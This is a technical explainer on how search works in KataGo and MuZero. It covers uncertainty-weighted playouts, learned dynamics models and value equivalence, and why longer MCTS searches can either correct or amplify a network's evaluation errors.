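With **uncertainty-weighted playouts**, KataGo's search gives more weight to evaluations with a low predicted error. An extra output of the network predicts its own short-term error. For example, if two leaves have values of 0.60 and 0, their plain average is 0.30. If the first has a much higher predicted error and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the average drops to 0.15.

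Růžička (2023), in *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sets out a version of the training target for CrazyAra, a program that plays chess and its variants. The network learns to predict the squared difference between its value at time t and

(1 − λ) · Σ_{t′≥t} λ^(t′−t) · S(t′)

where S(t′) is the search's evaluation at a later time t′. This λ is separate from the one in the bias correction. Růžička takes its value, 5/6, from KataGo, which puts the average evaluation in the sum five moves ahead.

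This should help most in the middle of a fight, when the next few moves may swing the evaluation. It protects much less against confident mistakes. If the network and the search both misjudge a group for the next thirty moves, their evaluations agree, the target is near zero, and the network learns to predict low uncertainty for a wrong evaluation.

There is little direct evidence for the weighting. The release notes for KataGo 1.9.0 report a gain of around 75 Elo from changes to the search, but they don't list the changes or give a separate measurement for each. According to the notes, about half of the gain might also apply to older networks, so the rest may depend on newer outputs such as the error prediction.

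Růžička ran out of time to test uncertainty weighting in CrazyAra. He did test another idea from KataGo, exploring a move more when the evaluations below it vary widely, but every version he tried played worse than the original program. The version closest to KataGo's was at least 217 Elo points weaker. The implementation may be partly responsible, because new moves get no exploration bonus if the measured variation starts at zero and multiplies that bonus. Still, a method that works in KataGo may need considerable adjustment elsewhere.

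The October 2025 release added an experimental cache that helps when a user steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a good move it had missed. The program stores what it learned and can use it when the user steps back to an earlier position. The feature is off by default, and it helps only after a user has guided KataGo to the missed move.

### KataGo in 2026

Volunteers have supplied the computing power for KataGo's training since November 2020. The training site lists more than 95 million self-play games from 1,413 contributors. A contributor known as hzy and the company ZhiziGo trained its strongest confidently rated network, released in April 2026. That network has 40 blocks of layers with 768 channels each, compared with 20 blocks and 256 channels in the final network of 2019. The site rates networks by playing them against each other, so a weakness they all share would not lower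 their ratings.

Since version 1.11.0, released in March 2022, KataGo's search has merged positions reached by different move orders instead of searching them separately. KataGo's own estimate of the benefit ranges from nothing to nearly 100 Elo, depending on the hardware and settings. The same version also explores new moves more readily when the moves already searched turn out worse than expected.

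KataGo had reached version 1.18.1 by the end of August 2026, according to the release list shown with KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. It has also introduced networks based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

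## What changes when MuZero also learns the rules and the rewards?

AlphaZero and KataGo learn to judge positions, but they don't learn the rules. When their search tries a move, ordinary code applies the rules to compute the next position. MuZero uses a neural network instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the source of the model used in the search as the main difference between AlphaZero and MuZero, since the search itself is nearly the same.

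AlphaZero's search needs the rules to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise and score a finished game. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero's search to use the rules only to list the legal moves at the root. In Atari games, MuZero also learns to predict the points it will score. In Go, chess and shogi it learns no separate reward, so its search evaluates positions using only the value estimate.

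### The three functions

MuZero's network has three parts, which its designers train together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰, an array of numbers. In Go, the input is the last eight board positions. In chess, it is the last 100, because some draws depend on much earlier moves. For Atari games, it is the last 32 screen images and the accompanying actions.

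The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a^k and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f, which has the same role as AlphaZero's network, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy prior and a value.

The hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of policies, values and rewards. Training doesn't require that the position can be reconstructed from it, or that it match the true state of the game in any other way.

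### One search through the model

Before each move, MuZero receives the current observations and the list of legal moves. It computes the root's hidden state with h and its priors with f, then removes illegal moves from the priors.

Each pass then follows the PUCT rule down the tree, much as in AlphaZero. At the edge of the tree, the program runs g once to get a new hidden state and reward, and f once to get the new state's priors and value. It stores these and carries the result back up. For a leaf l moves below the root, the return from the root is

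G = r¹ + γr² + … + γ^{l−1}r^l + γ^l v^l

Suppose that in an Atari game the network predicts no reward for the first move, 10 points for the second, and a further 50 from the leaf onward. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the return is 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.67. The network predicts both the rewards and the leaf's value. In board games there are no intermediate rewards to add, so the search uses only the leaf's value.

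Atari scores have no fixed range, so they are hard to weigh against the exploration bonus. MuZero therefore rescales its averages to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest averages in the tree so far. If those are 40 and 60, an average of 55 becomes 0.75.

After the last pass, MuZero chooses a move based on the visit counts and plays it in the real game. It then builds a new root from the real observation that follows, so errors in the predicted positions can build up within one search but don't carry over to the next.

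Below the root, nothing stops the search from trying an illegal move. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the search still works because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games, but some illegal moves still get through. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero programs with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. In a search tree from Gomoku (five in a row), they found a branch that placed a stone on an occupied point, where the decoded board was blurry.

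### Training over five steps

Like AlphaZero, MuZero trains on its own games. For each training example, the program picks a time t in a stored game and computes the hidden state from the observations up to then. It then feeds the next K real moves into g one after another, without looking at the positions they led to. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. The loss is

loss = c‖θ‖² + Σ_{k=0}^{K} (policy error_k + value error_k + reward error_k)

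The policy error measures how far the predicted policy p^k is from the search's visit shares. The value error compares the predicted value v^k with a value label z, and the reward error compares the predicted reward r^k with the observed reward u. The labels for step k come from time t + k in the stored game. The first term penalises large weights, as in AlphaZero. No term compares a hidden state with the real next position, so the dynamics function learns only from gradients that flow back through it from the later predictions.

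For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term, and z is the final result of the game. For Atari games, z is

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}u_{t+n} + γ^n ν_{t+n}

with n = 10, where ν is the search's own value estimate ten steps later. Since 0.997^10 is about 0.97, that estimate counts almost in full. The Atari value label is thus a mixture of ten real rewards and a forecast, whereas the board-game label is a real result.

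The environment still gives MuZero a new observation after every real move, the legal moves in the current position, the rewards or the final result, and a signal when a game has ended. But MuZero cannot consult the rules about moves that nobody has played.

### What happens when a game ends inside the tree

When AlphaZero's search reaches a checkmate, it stops there and uses the true result. MuZero's search, according to Schrittwieser and colleagues, "always uses the value predicted by the network" and can continue past the end of the game.

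MuZero's training treats finished positions as absorbing, meaning that any further move leaves the game unchanged. The network should then keep predicting the same result however far the search goes past the end of the game.

The result given by the rules therefore affects MuZero's search only through what the network learned from earlier games. In the earlier example, a move had ten visits averaging 0.30. If the next 1,000 passes all reached a checkmate worth +1, which MuZero's network valued at only 0.7, the move's average would be 0.99 in AlphaZero and 0.70 in MuZero. Further passes with the same estimate would not raise MuZero's average above 0.7.

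This may seldom matter in practice, because a finished game is usually easy to recognise. Guei and colleagues found that the proportion of impossible positions beyond the end of the game grew as the real game neared its end and as the search got larger. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. They then ran the model for 100 steps past the end of 500 Gomoku games. The values stayed accurate for about the first 10 steps, although training covered only five steps at a time.

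The networks tested were much smaller than DeepMind's. The decoder also added a training signal that MuZero normally lacks, although it did not noticeably change overall playing strength. The games came from recent training, so this test provides little information about unusual finished positions.

### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

The theory behind this design is value equivalence, the principle that a model needs to predict values correctly and can ignore everything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a strong form of it. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

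ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

where v_π is the value of following π in the real environment and ṽ_π is its value in the model.

This can leave much of the model unconstrained. If part of the state has no effect on values, such as the background picture in a video game, the model can predict anything for it. Grimm and colleagues also trained a model of Four Rooms, a small grid world where an agent walks between connected rooms. The model allowed many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but its errors balanced out, so it still gave the right value for every policy.

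A model is good enough for planning if it is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always choose the same move in the same state. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in such a model is also the best policy in the real environment.

The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from the set. Suppose move A draws and move B wins, but the program always plays A, so its policy has a value of 0 in this position. A model in which A draws and B loses also gives that policy a value of 0, so the model can be proper value equivalent for the program's own policy. But a perfect search of that model would choose A, even though B wins in the real game.

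MuZero's training is closer to this second case. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the algorithm and under a smoothness assumption, that making MuZero's loss small also makes the model's value errors small for the policy MuZero currently plays. They don't prove this for the other policies that a search might need to compare. In practice, exploration and games from older versions of the program give the model some experience of other policies.

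They also tried to widen the set by storing earlier policies and training the model to predict their values too. This slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

Games of chance raise a different problem. MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each move. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's loss can recover the correct values with a deterministic model, but may fail if the model samples random outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides a game and heads wins. If the model samples heads when the real coin landed on tails, the loss pulls the value of heads towards a defeat. Over many games, the values of heads and tails both drift towards the average, even if the model predicts the coin's odds perfectly. Chess, shogi and Go have no chance events, and MuZero's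 model is deterministic, so this fault doesn't affect it in those games.

### How well the model evaluates unfamiliar play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far MuZero achieves value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then took a state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the real rewards with the ones the model predicted:

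error = |Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γ^k r_{t+k} − Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γ^k r̂_{t+k}|

where r is the real reward and r̂ the predicted one. The comparison leaves out the value network, so it tests only the learned rules and rewards.

For the agents' own policies, the error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew with length, even within the range that training covered (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their data.

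He and colleagues next evaluated every possible eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every possible four-action sequence in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' play became less varied.

Another experiment used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits how much search can improve the agent, because the search won't find better play if the model undervalues it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

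A final set of experiments measured what this does to planning. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the quality of the search depended more directly on the model. They then ran the search with and without the policy prior, and with the learned model or the real simulator:

| Task | Learned model, no policy prior | Learned model with policy prior |
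|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, far worse than with the real simulator | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but no better than the policy alone |

The policy prior seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Searches that used the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than searches without it, and the model's value errors along their paths were smaller.

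Learning the rules changes the trade-off in exploration. In AlphaZero, a low prior can cause the search to overlook a winning move, but exploring more widely will eventually find it because the tree uses the exact rules. In MuZero, wider exploration can also take the search into positions that the model predicts badly. A stronger prior helps the search avoid moves that look good only because of model errors, but makes it harder to find good moves that the prior underrates.

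The experiments may overstate the problem for board games, since He and colleagues did not test any. Their measure also depends on predicted rewards, which MuZero doesn't learn to predict in Go, chess or shogi. I expect the general pattern to hold there to some degree, because MuZero's board-game model also learns only from games that were played, but these results don't show how large the errors would be.

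### What the hidden states contain

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked inside the model in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the real state completely. MuZero's hidden state had four numbers, which de Vries and colleagues projected into three dimensions and plotted.

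The plot showed a bent and stretched version of the real map of positions and velocities, although MuZero was never trained to reproduce it. Low-value states were on one side and high-value states on the other. Some states that are adjacent on the real map were far apart in the hidden space, because the car needs many actions to get from one to the other.

MuZero can compute the hidden state for a later point in a game by applying h to the real observation at that point, or by starting from an earlier observation and applying g once for each action. De Vries and colleagues found that the resulting paths often diverged into different regions of the hidden space.

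Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, which studies a much simpler setting with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Rotating all the hidden states there can leave the predicted costs unchanged, so a method that learns only from costs may use different coordinates before and after a step. They suggest predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates explicitly. They also prove that, with enough data, a method resembling MuZero's finds a nearly optimal controller in this setting.

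The model can still be useful when the two paths separate. De Vries and colleagues let their agents see the real state only once every few steps, so the agents had to rely on the model in between. All the agents still solved Mountain Car with one observation every 10 steps. One version, with an extra penalty for letting the two paths drift apart, still solved it with one observation every 200 steps, though this was a single run. The penalty also sped up learning in Mountain Car but gave no clear benefit in Cart Pole.

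Guei and colleagues' decoded pictures suggest that MuZero models boards better than video games. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the stones stayed clear for the first few predicted moves but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects became blurry or disappeared. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from a real observation.

They also compared values from predicted states with values from real observations. In Go, the error was much smaller after averaging over 15 or 30 successive states, probably because the individual estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging made little difference in Pong, where the errors tended to be in the same direction.

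### MuZero's results and its successors

DeepMind's full-size MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games with this imperfect kind of model, even though its network had 16 blocks of layers and AlphaZero's had 20. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave both programs up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches used in training. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules.

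On the 57 Atari games, they compared MuZero with programs that learn without a model. A score of 0% means random play and 100% matches a human tester:

| Program | Frames of play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network to get fresher training labels, so it needs less new play. The average scores don't show that MuZero failed at some games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where human testers scored 4,753 and 6,464 points. Rewards are rare in both games, so a program that learns its rewards from experience has very little to learn from.

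Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. The average Atari score levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

Some recent successors to MuZero keep the learned model but change its form. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces the single hidden state with a set of slots for separate objects, but the search still runs entirely on learned predictions.

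Other researchers have returned to explicit rules, now written by a language model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of a game and some sample play, and it writes Python code for the moves, their legality and the end of the game. Tree search then runs on that code. The version in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) includes a function that returns each player's payoff in a finished game, so the search again uses an explicit result.

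This can work very well in small games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), tree search using code models with perfect transition accuracy beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. People can also read and test such code much more easily than MuZero's hidden states. But the language model can make mistakes in the payoff function it writes, and if that function scores a finished game wrongly, the search will use the wrong result every time it reaches that position.

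## When does more search correct a wrong estimate, and when does it make the choice worse?

Suppose the network gives the position after one of White's moves a value of +0.6, but its true value is −0.5. If the network correctly values each later position at −0.5, the search corrects the error, and the move's average falls to −0.39 after 10 visits and −0.49 after 100. If the network makes the same mistake in the later positions, the average stays near +0.6 however long the search runs.

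More search can also amplify an error. A short search picks a sound move, but a longer one switches to an overrated move. Whether more search corrects or amplifies an error depends largely on whether the errors at different leaves are related and on how the search chooses between moves.

### Shared and independent errors

Write the network's estimate at leaf i as

v_i = v + b + e_i

Here v is the true value, which for simplicity is the same at every leaf below the move. All the leaves share the error b, while e_i varies independently from leaf to leaf, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average over n leaves is then wrong by b plus a random amount with standard deviation σ/√n. With b = 0.4 and σ = 0.2:

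| Leaves | Shared error | Typical independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

The argument by Silver and colleagues that errors tend to cancel over a large subtree applies to the last column only.

Errors at different leaves are likely to be partly correlated, because the same network evaluates every leaf and the positions may differ by only a few stones. A network that evaluates a dead group as alive in one position will probably do so in most positions that contain the group. If each error has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ²ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 10,000 leaves reduces the variance about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

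A shared error affects the choice only if it is larger for some moves than for others. If the network overrates every legal move by 0.4, their order stays the same. If it overrates only one move by 0.4, the search ranks that move above any alternative that is less than 0.4 better.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several estimates introduces a bias of its own. As Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse*, the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high even if every estimate is right on average, because a lucky error helps an option to be chosen. For equally good moves with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by these amounts on average:

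| Moves compared | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

This does no harm if the moves are equally good. But suppose one move is worth 0 and the network estimates it exactly, while the others are worth −0.2 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 9 bad moves, the good one has the highest estimate 81% of the time. With 99 bad moves, that falls to 10%. Considering more moves makes the choice much worse, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

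The bias is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average shortfall for a choice among three options. If the true values are equal, the chosen option's true value is 0.85 standard deviations below its estimate. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

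Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, the true values vary around a known mean with standard deviation τ, and the estimation errors have standard deviation σ. We then keep only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's distance from the mean. If τ and σ are equal, an estimate 0.4 above the mean becomes 0.2 above it. The adjustment can change the order of the moves only if some estimates are less reliable than others, because equally reliable estimates all shrink by the same proportion.

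MCTS makes no such adjustment, but its averaging weakens the curse. If each of the 100 moves has 100 independent leaves below it, the errors in the averages shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, and the expected overestimate shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025. On the opponent's turns, the search favors replies that look worse for White than they are. This biases the estimate downward, so the two biases partly offset each other.

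The curse remains when a move has few visits or when the leaves below it share an error. If that shared error varies between moves with a standard deviation of 0.1, adding leaves doesn't reduce it, and the estimate for the best-looking of 100 moves is still 0.25 too high on average. This is one basis for the broader argument that planners tend to select options that their evaluators overestimate.

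### Why the policy prior protects short searches more than long ones

The policy prior also limits the curse by directing most visits to a few moves. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes this precise. The paper's analysis shows that AlphaZero's visit shares y approximately maximise

Σ_a y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part rewards visits to moves with high average values. KL(P, y) measures how far the visit shares y are from the prior P, and λ sets the penalty for that distance. When the total number of visits N is large, λ is approximately c_puct/√N, so a search with 100 times as many visits gives the prior a tenth of the weight.

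At the maximum, according to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), all moves have equal exploration scores, so we can work out the shares for a simple case. Move A has a prior of 0.9 and is worth 0, which the network estimates correctly. Move B has a prior of 0.1 and is worth −0.3, but the network overrates every position below it by 0.4, so its average stays at +0.1. With c_puct at 1.1, the visits divide roughly like this:

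| Total visits | Share to A | Share to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90% |

The program plays A after a short search but switches to B at about 300 visits. The network makes the same wrong estimates in both searches, but the longer search relies on them more.

If B really were worth +0.1, the same table would show the search correcting for a prior that was too low. The visit counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

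The slight drop in MuZero's Atari scores in longer searches may be a mild case of amplification.

### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found that deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions in some artificial games, an effect called lookahead pathology. In these games, each end of the game tree was a win or a loss independently of the others, so a position provided little information about its neighbours.

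A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a player always has two moves. Exactly one of them wins in a won position, and neither wins in a lost position. An evaluator labels each position as won or lost for the player to move, with an independent 10% chance of error at each position.

With a search one move ahead, a lost position appears won if the evaluator misjudges at least one of the two next positions, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A won position appears lost if the evaluator misjudges the position after the winning move but not the other one, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Repeating the calculation gives an error rate for both kinds of position of about 17% after two moves and about 27% after four. Evaluating the current position directly would have been more accurate, even though the minimax search is executed perfectly.

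The calculation assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth. If the evaluator were much more accurate near the end of the game, deeper search could still help.

**Critical win-loss games.** Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether MCTS can have the same problem. They tested UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no policy prior. At each position UCT explores the move with the highest value of

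Q + c · √(log n_parent / n_move)

where Q is the average evaluation below the move, the n's are visit counts, and c controls exploration.

The artificial games have two players and no draws. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. From a winning position, the program that generates the game picks one move at random to preserve the win, and each other move loses with a fixed probability called the critical rate. Every move from a winning position preserves the win when the critical rate is 0, and exactly one does when it is 1.

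Nguyen and Ramanujan prove the following for a critical rate of 1. UCT with a budget of N nodes shows lookahead pathology if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

even if its evaluator is perfect. So large a constant makes UCT search the tree almost evenly, layer by layer, and average the results. Suppose there are two moves at each turn and White is winning. Under White's two possible moves, the share of positions that are won for White changes with depth:

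| Turns after White's move | Under the winning move | Under the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

The difference between the average evaluations for White's two moves halves with each further turn. Evaluating only the two positions right after White's move would be enough to choose correctly, but deeper layers contain far more positions and dominate the average. Eventually the two averages are so close that UCT's choice is almost random. The evaluations are all correct, and the error comes from averaging them as though both sides chose their moves at random.

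For N = 10,000, the theorem requires c to be at least 233,000, whereas the standard formula for a single repeated choice uses about 1.4. The experiments are therefore more informative about ordinary settings.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. The games were 50 moves deep, so the search seldom reached the end. To imitate a realistic evaluator, they sampled scores from the distributions that the chess program Stockfish produces for won and lost positions. They divided UCT's accuracy at each number of iterations by its accuracy at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 meant that more search had reduced accuracy.

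At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator in the main experiment. This pathology also appeared in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep. At a critical rate of 0.9, it was clearest with many legal moves and more even exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search showed a similar pathology, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

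These results don't transfer directly to AlphaZero, whose policy prior keeps the search from spreading evenly if it assigns high probability to the good moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether MCTS shows this pathology in real games.

### Why real games mostly escape

The usual explanation is local similarity, meaning that nearby positions tend to have similar values. In Go, a large lead normally survives an ordinary move, and a player who is ahead often has many winning moves. So positions deeper in the tree still contain information about the move at the root.

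In a 2010 review that Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise, Nau and colleagues found that minimax pathology, where deeper search leads to worse choices, was strongest when there were many legal moves, neighbouring positions had little similarity and the evaluator gave only a few distinct scores. They found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games. Earlier work had shown that similarity between neighbouring positions could be enough to remove the pathology.

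Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested it on random game trees where lines of play that shared most of their moves tended to have similar results. Each move had a hidden number, and the sum of the numbers along a line decided the winner. UCT's rate of wrong choices fell towards zero with more search. With B moves at each turn and D turns, it needed on the order of B^(D/2) passes, about the same as alpha-beta, the efficient form of minimax that older chess programs used. With two moves and 20 turns, that is about a thousand passes for a tree with about a million endings.

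But similarity is only part of the explanation. Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran UCT on small versions of the older games with independent results and found little or no pathology. They concluded that MCTS goes wrong in this way only in larger games with more structure.

Chess is harder to explain this way. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in several samples of about 20,000 chess positions each, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. About 40% to 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9, within the range where UCT did badly. Yet in Braun's chess matches, more search increased playing strength at every budget up to 100,000. One possible reason is that many losing moves in chess are obvious, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it. The policy prior gives those moves few visits, and a good network immediately assigns a low value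 to the positions they lead to. Another possible reason is that critical rates vary within a real game but stay fixed in the artificial games.

Similarity between nearby positions keeps averaging informative about their true values, but it also makes a learned evaluator's errors more likely to persist. A network that represents nearby positions similarly will probably make similar mistakes in them.

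### What the convergence guarantee covers

Kocsis and Szepesvári first proved that UCT, a form of MCTS, eventually finds the best move in decision problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards within a known range. As the number of passes n grows, the error in UCT's expected value estimate shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing the wrong move approaches zero.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that one step of the proof relies on a form of independence that tree search doesn't have. The results from a position depend on moves chosen inside its subtree, and those choices depend on earlier results. They prove convergence for a corrected version with a different exploration bonus, which grows with the fourth root of the position's total visits and shrinks with the square root of the move's own visits.

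AlphaGo Zero's PUCT bonus is similar in form to the one Shah and colleagues analyze. They regard the similarity as support for AlphaGo Zero's choice, but their theorem doesn't directly cover it.

The theorem is especially useful here because it includes an imperfect evaluator at the leaves. For a search to a fixed depth H,

|E[V̂_n(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(η−1))

V̂_n(s) is the estimate after n passes, V*(s) is the best achievable value, γ is the discount factor, and ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error at any position. The constant η is at least ½ and below 1, so the last term shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

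More passes reduce only that last term. Discounting shrinks the evaluator's error, because rewards further in the future count for less. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 and a depth of 50, an evaluator error of 0.4 still contributes up to 0.34. The theorem requires a discount factor below 1, but board games use exactly 1, so discounting would not reduce the error there.

The formula gives an upper limit on the error. The actual error may be much smaller, because the search might reach positions that the network evaluates well, or the errors may partly cancel. But if the network is wrong at a fixed depth, more passes to that depth cannot by themselves guarantee the right value, however many there are.

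AlphaZero's search has no fixed depth, so with unlimited time and memory it could follow every line to the end of the game and score the result by the rules. MuZero scores even finished positions with its network, so unlimited search would not guarantee that it reaches the true value.

The theorem by Shah and colleagues applies to a single decision-maker in an environment without chance. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) uses the same kind of bound for two-player games. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits Cömer and colleagues (2025) with extending the analysis to environments with chance.

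### How long convergence can take

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a simple problem in which UCT takes an extremely long time to find the best result. A player can stop or continue at each of D steps. With D = 10, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, and each later stop gives 0.1 less, down to 0. Continuing through all ten steps gives a reward of 1.

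Until the search has reached the end, continuing always looks worse than stopping. UCT continues only when the exploration bonus outweighs that difference, which has to happen at nearly every step along the path. These delays compound, so the number of visits UCT needs grows as a series of nested exponentials, and the number of exponentials increases roughly in line with D.

The original proof contained an oversight for rewards between 0 and 1. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired it and analysed AlphaZero's formula with equal priors for both actions. If m_d is the number of visits to the position after d steps, then

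m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / (cD))²

where c is c_puct times the prior. Once the visit counts are large enough, each step closer to the root roughly squares the number of visits required, apart from the division by cD. The total is at least 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), where O(log D) is a correction that grows only with the logarithm of D. A breadth-first search, which simply visits every position layer by layer, needs on the order of 2^D visits.

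The result assumes that the search keeps returning to branches whose outcomes are already known, or that the tree below them never ends. It would not apply to an algorithm that visited each finished position only once. A policy prior that favored continuing would also help, while one that favored stopping would hurt.

A single misleading reward can greatly delay a search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) considers a tree with two moves at every position. One move from the root leads to a reward of α, and the other leads to a single position at depth d with a reward of 1. With equal priors and c_puct set to 2, an AlphaZero-style search needs at least (α · 2^(d−1))² visits to find that position, while breadth-first search needs at most 2^(d+1). For α = 0.5 and d = 11, these bounds are 262,144 and 4,096 visits.

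An evaluation that is too high near the root could have the same effect as the misleading reward. The search would eventually correct it, but with any practical amount of search the program would keep choosing the wrong move.

Both problems have one decision-maker and a single good outcome hidden among many worse ones. Nguyen and Ramanujan note that this cannot happen in the same way in a two-player game, because a winning strategy must work against every reply and so leads to many winning endings. But a single strong reply can still be hidden in a two-player game.

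### Shallow traps

A shallow trap is a position in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied such positions in 2010 to explain why UCT beat minimax programs at Go but not at chess. They attributed the difference to properties of the games' search trees, according to the abstract quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. Chess has many shallow traps, and UCT tends to misjudge them.

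Suppose White plays a move to which Black has 30 replies. One reply wins by force for Black, and each of the others has a value of +0.5 for White. Minimax gives White's move a value of −1 once it finds the forced win. If MCTS has visited each reply equally often, its average is (29 × 0.5 − 1)/30 = +0.45. The average falls as the search sends more visits to the winning reply, but it stays above zero until that reply has received a third of all visits.

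The search may undervalue the winning reply at first. If that reply requires Black to sacrifice a piece, the position looks good for White until the search has gone a few moves deeper, and meanwhile Black's other replies get most of the visits. A minimax program that examines every line to that depth will find the winning reply.

Silver and colleagues report that, before AlphaZero, chess programs using traditional MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. AlphaZero's network reduces this weakness in two ways. Its value estimate can account for some traps before the search has played them out, and its policy prior can direct visits to the winning reply early. Both depend on what the network has learned, so they may fail for a trap that rarely occurs in self-play.

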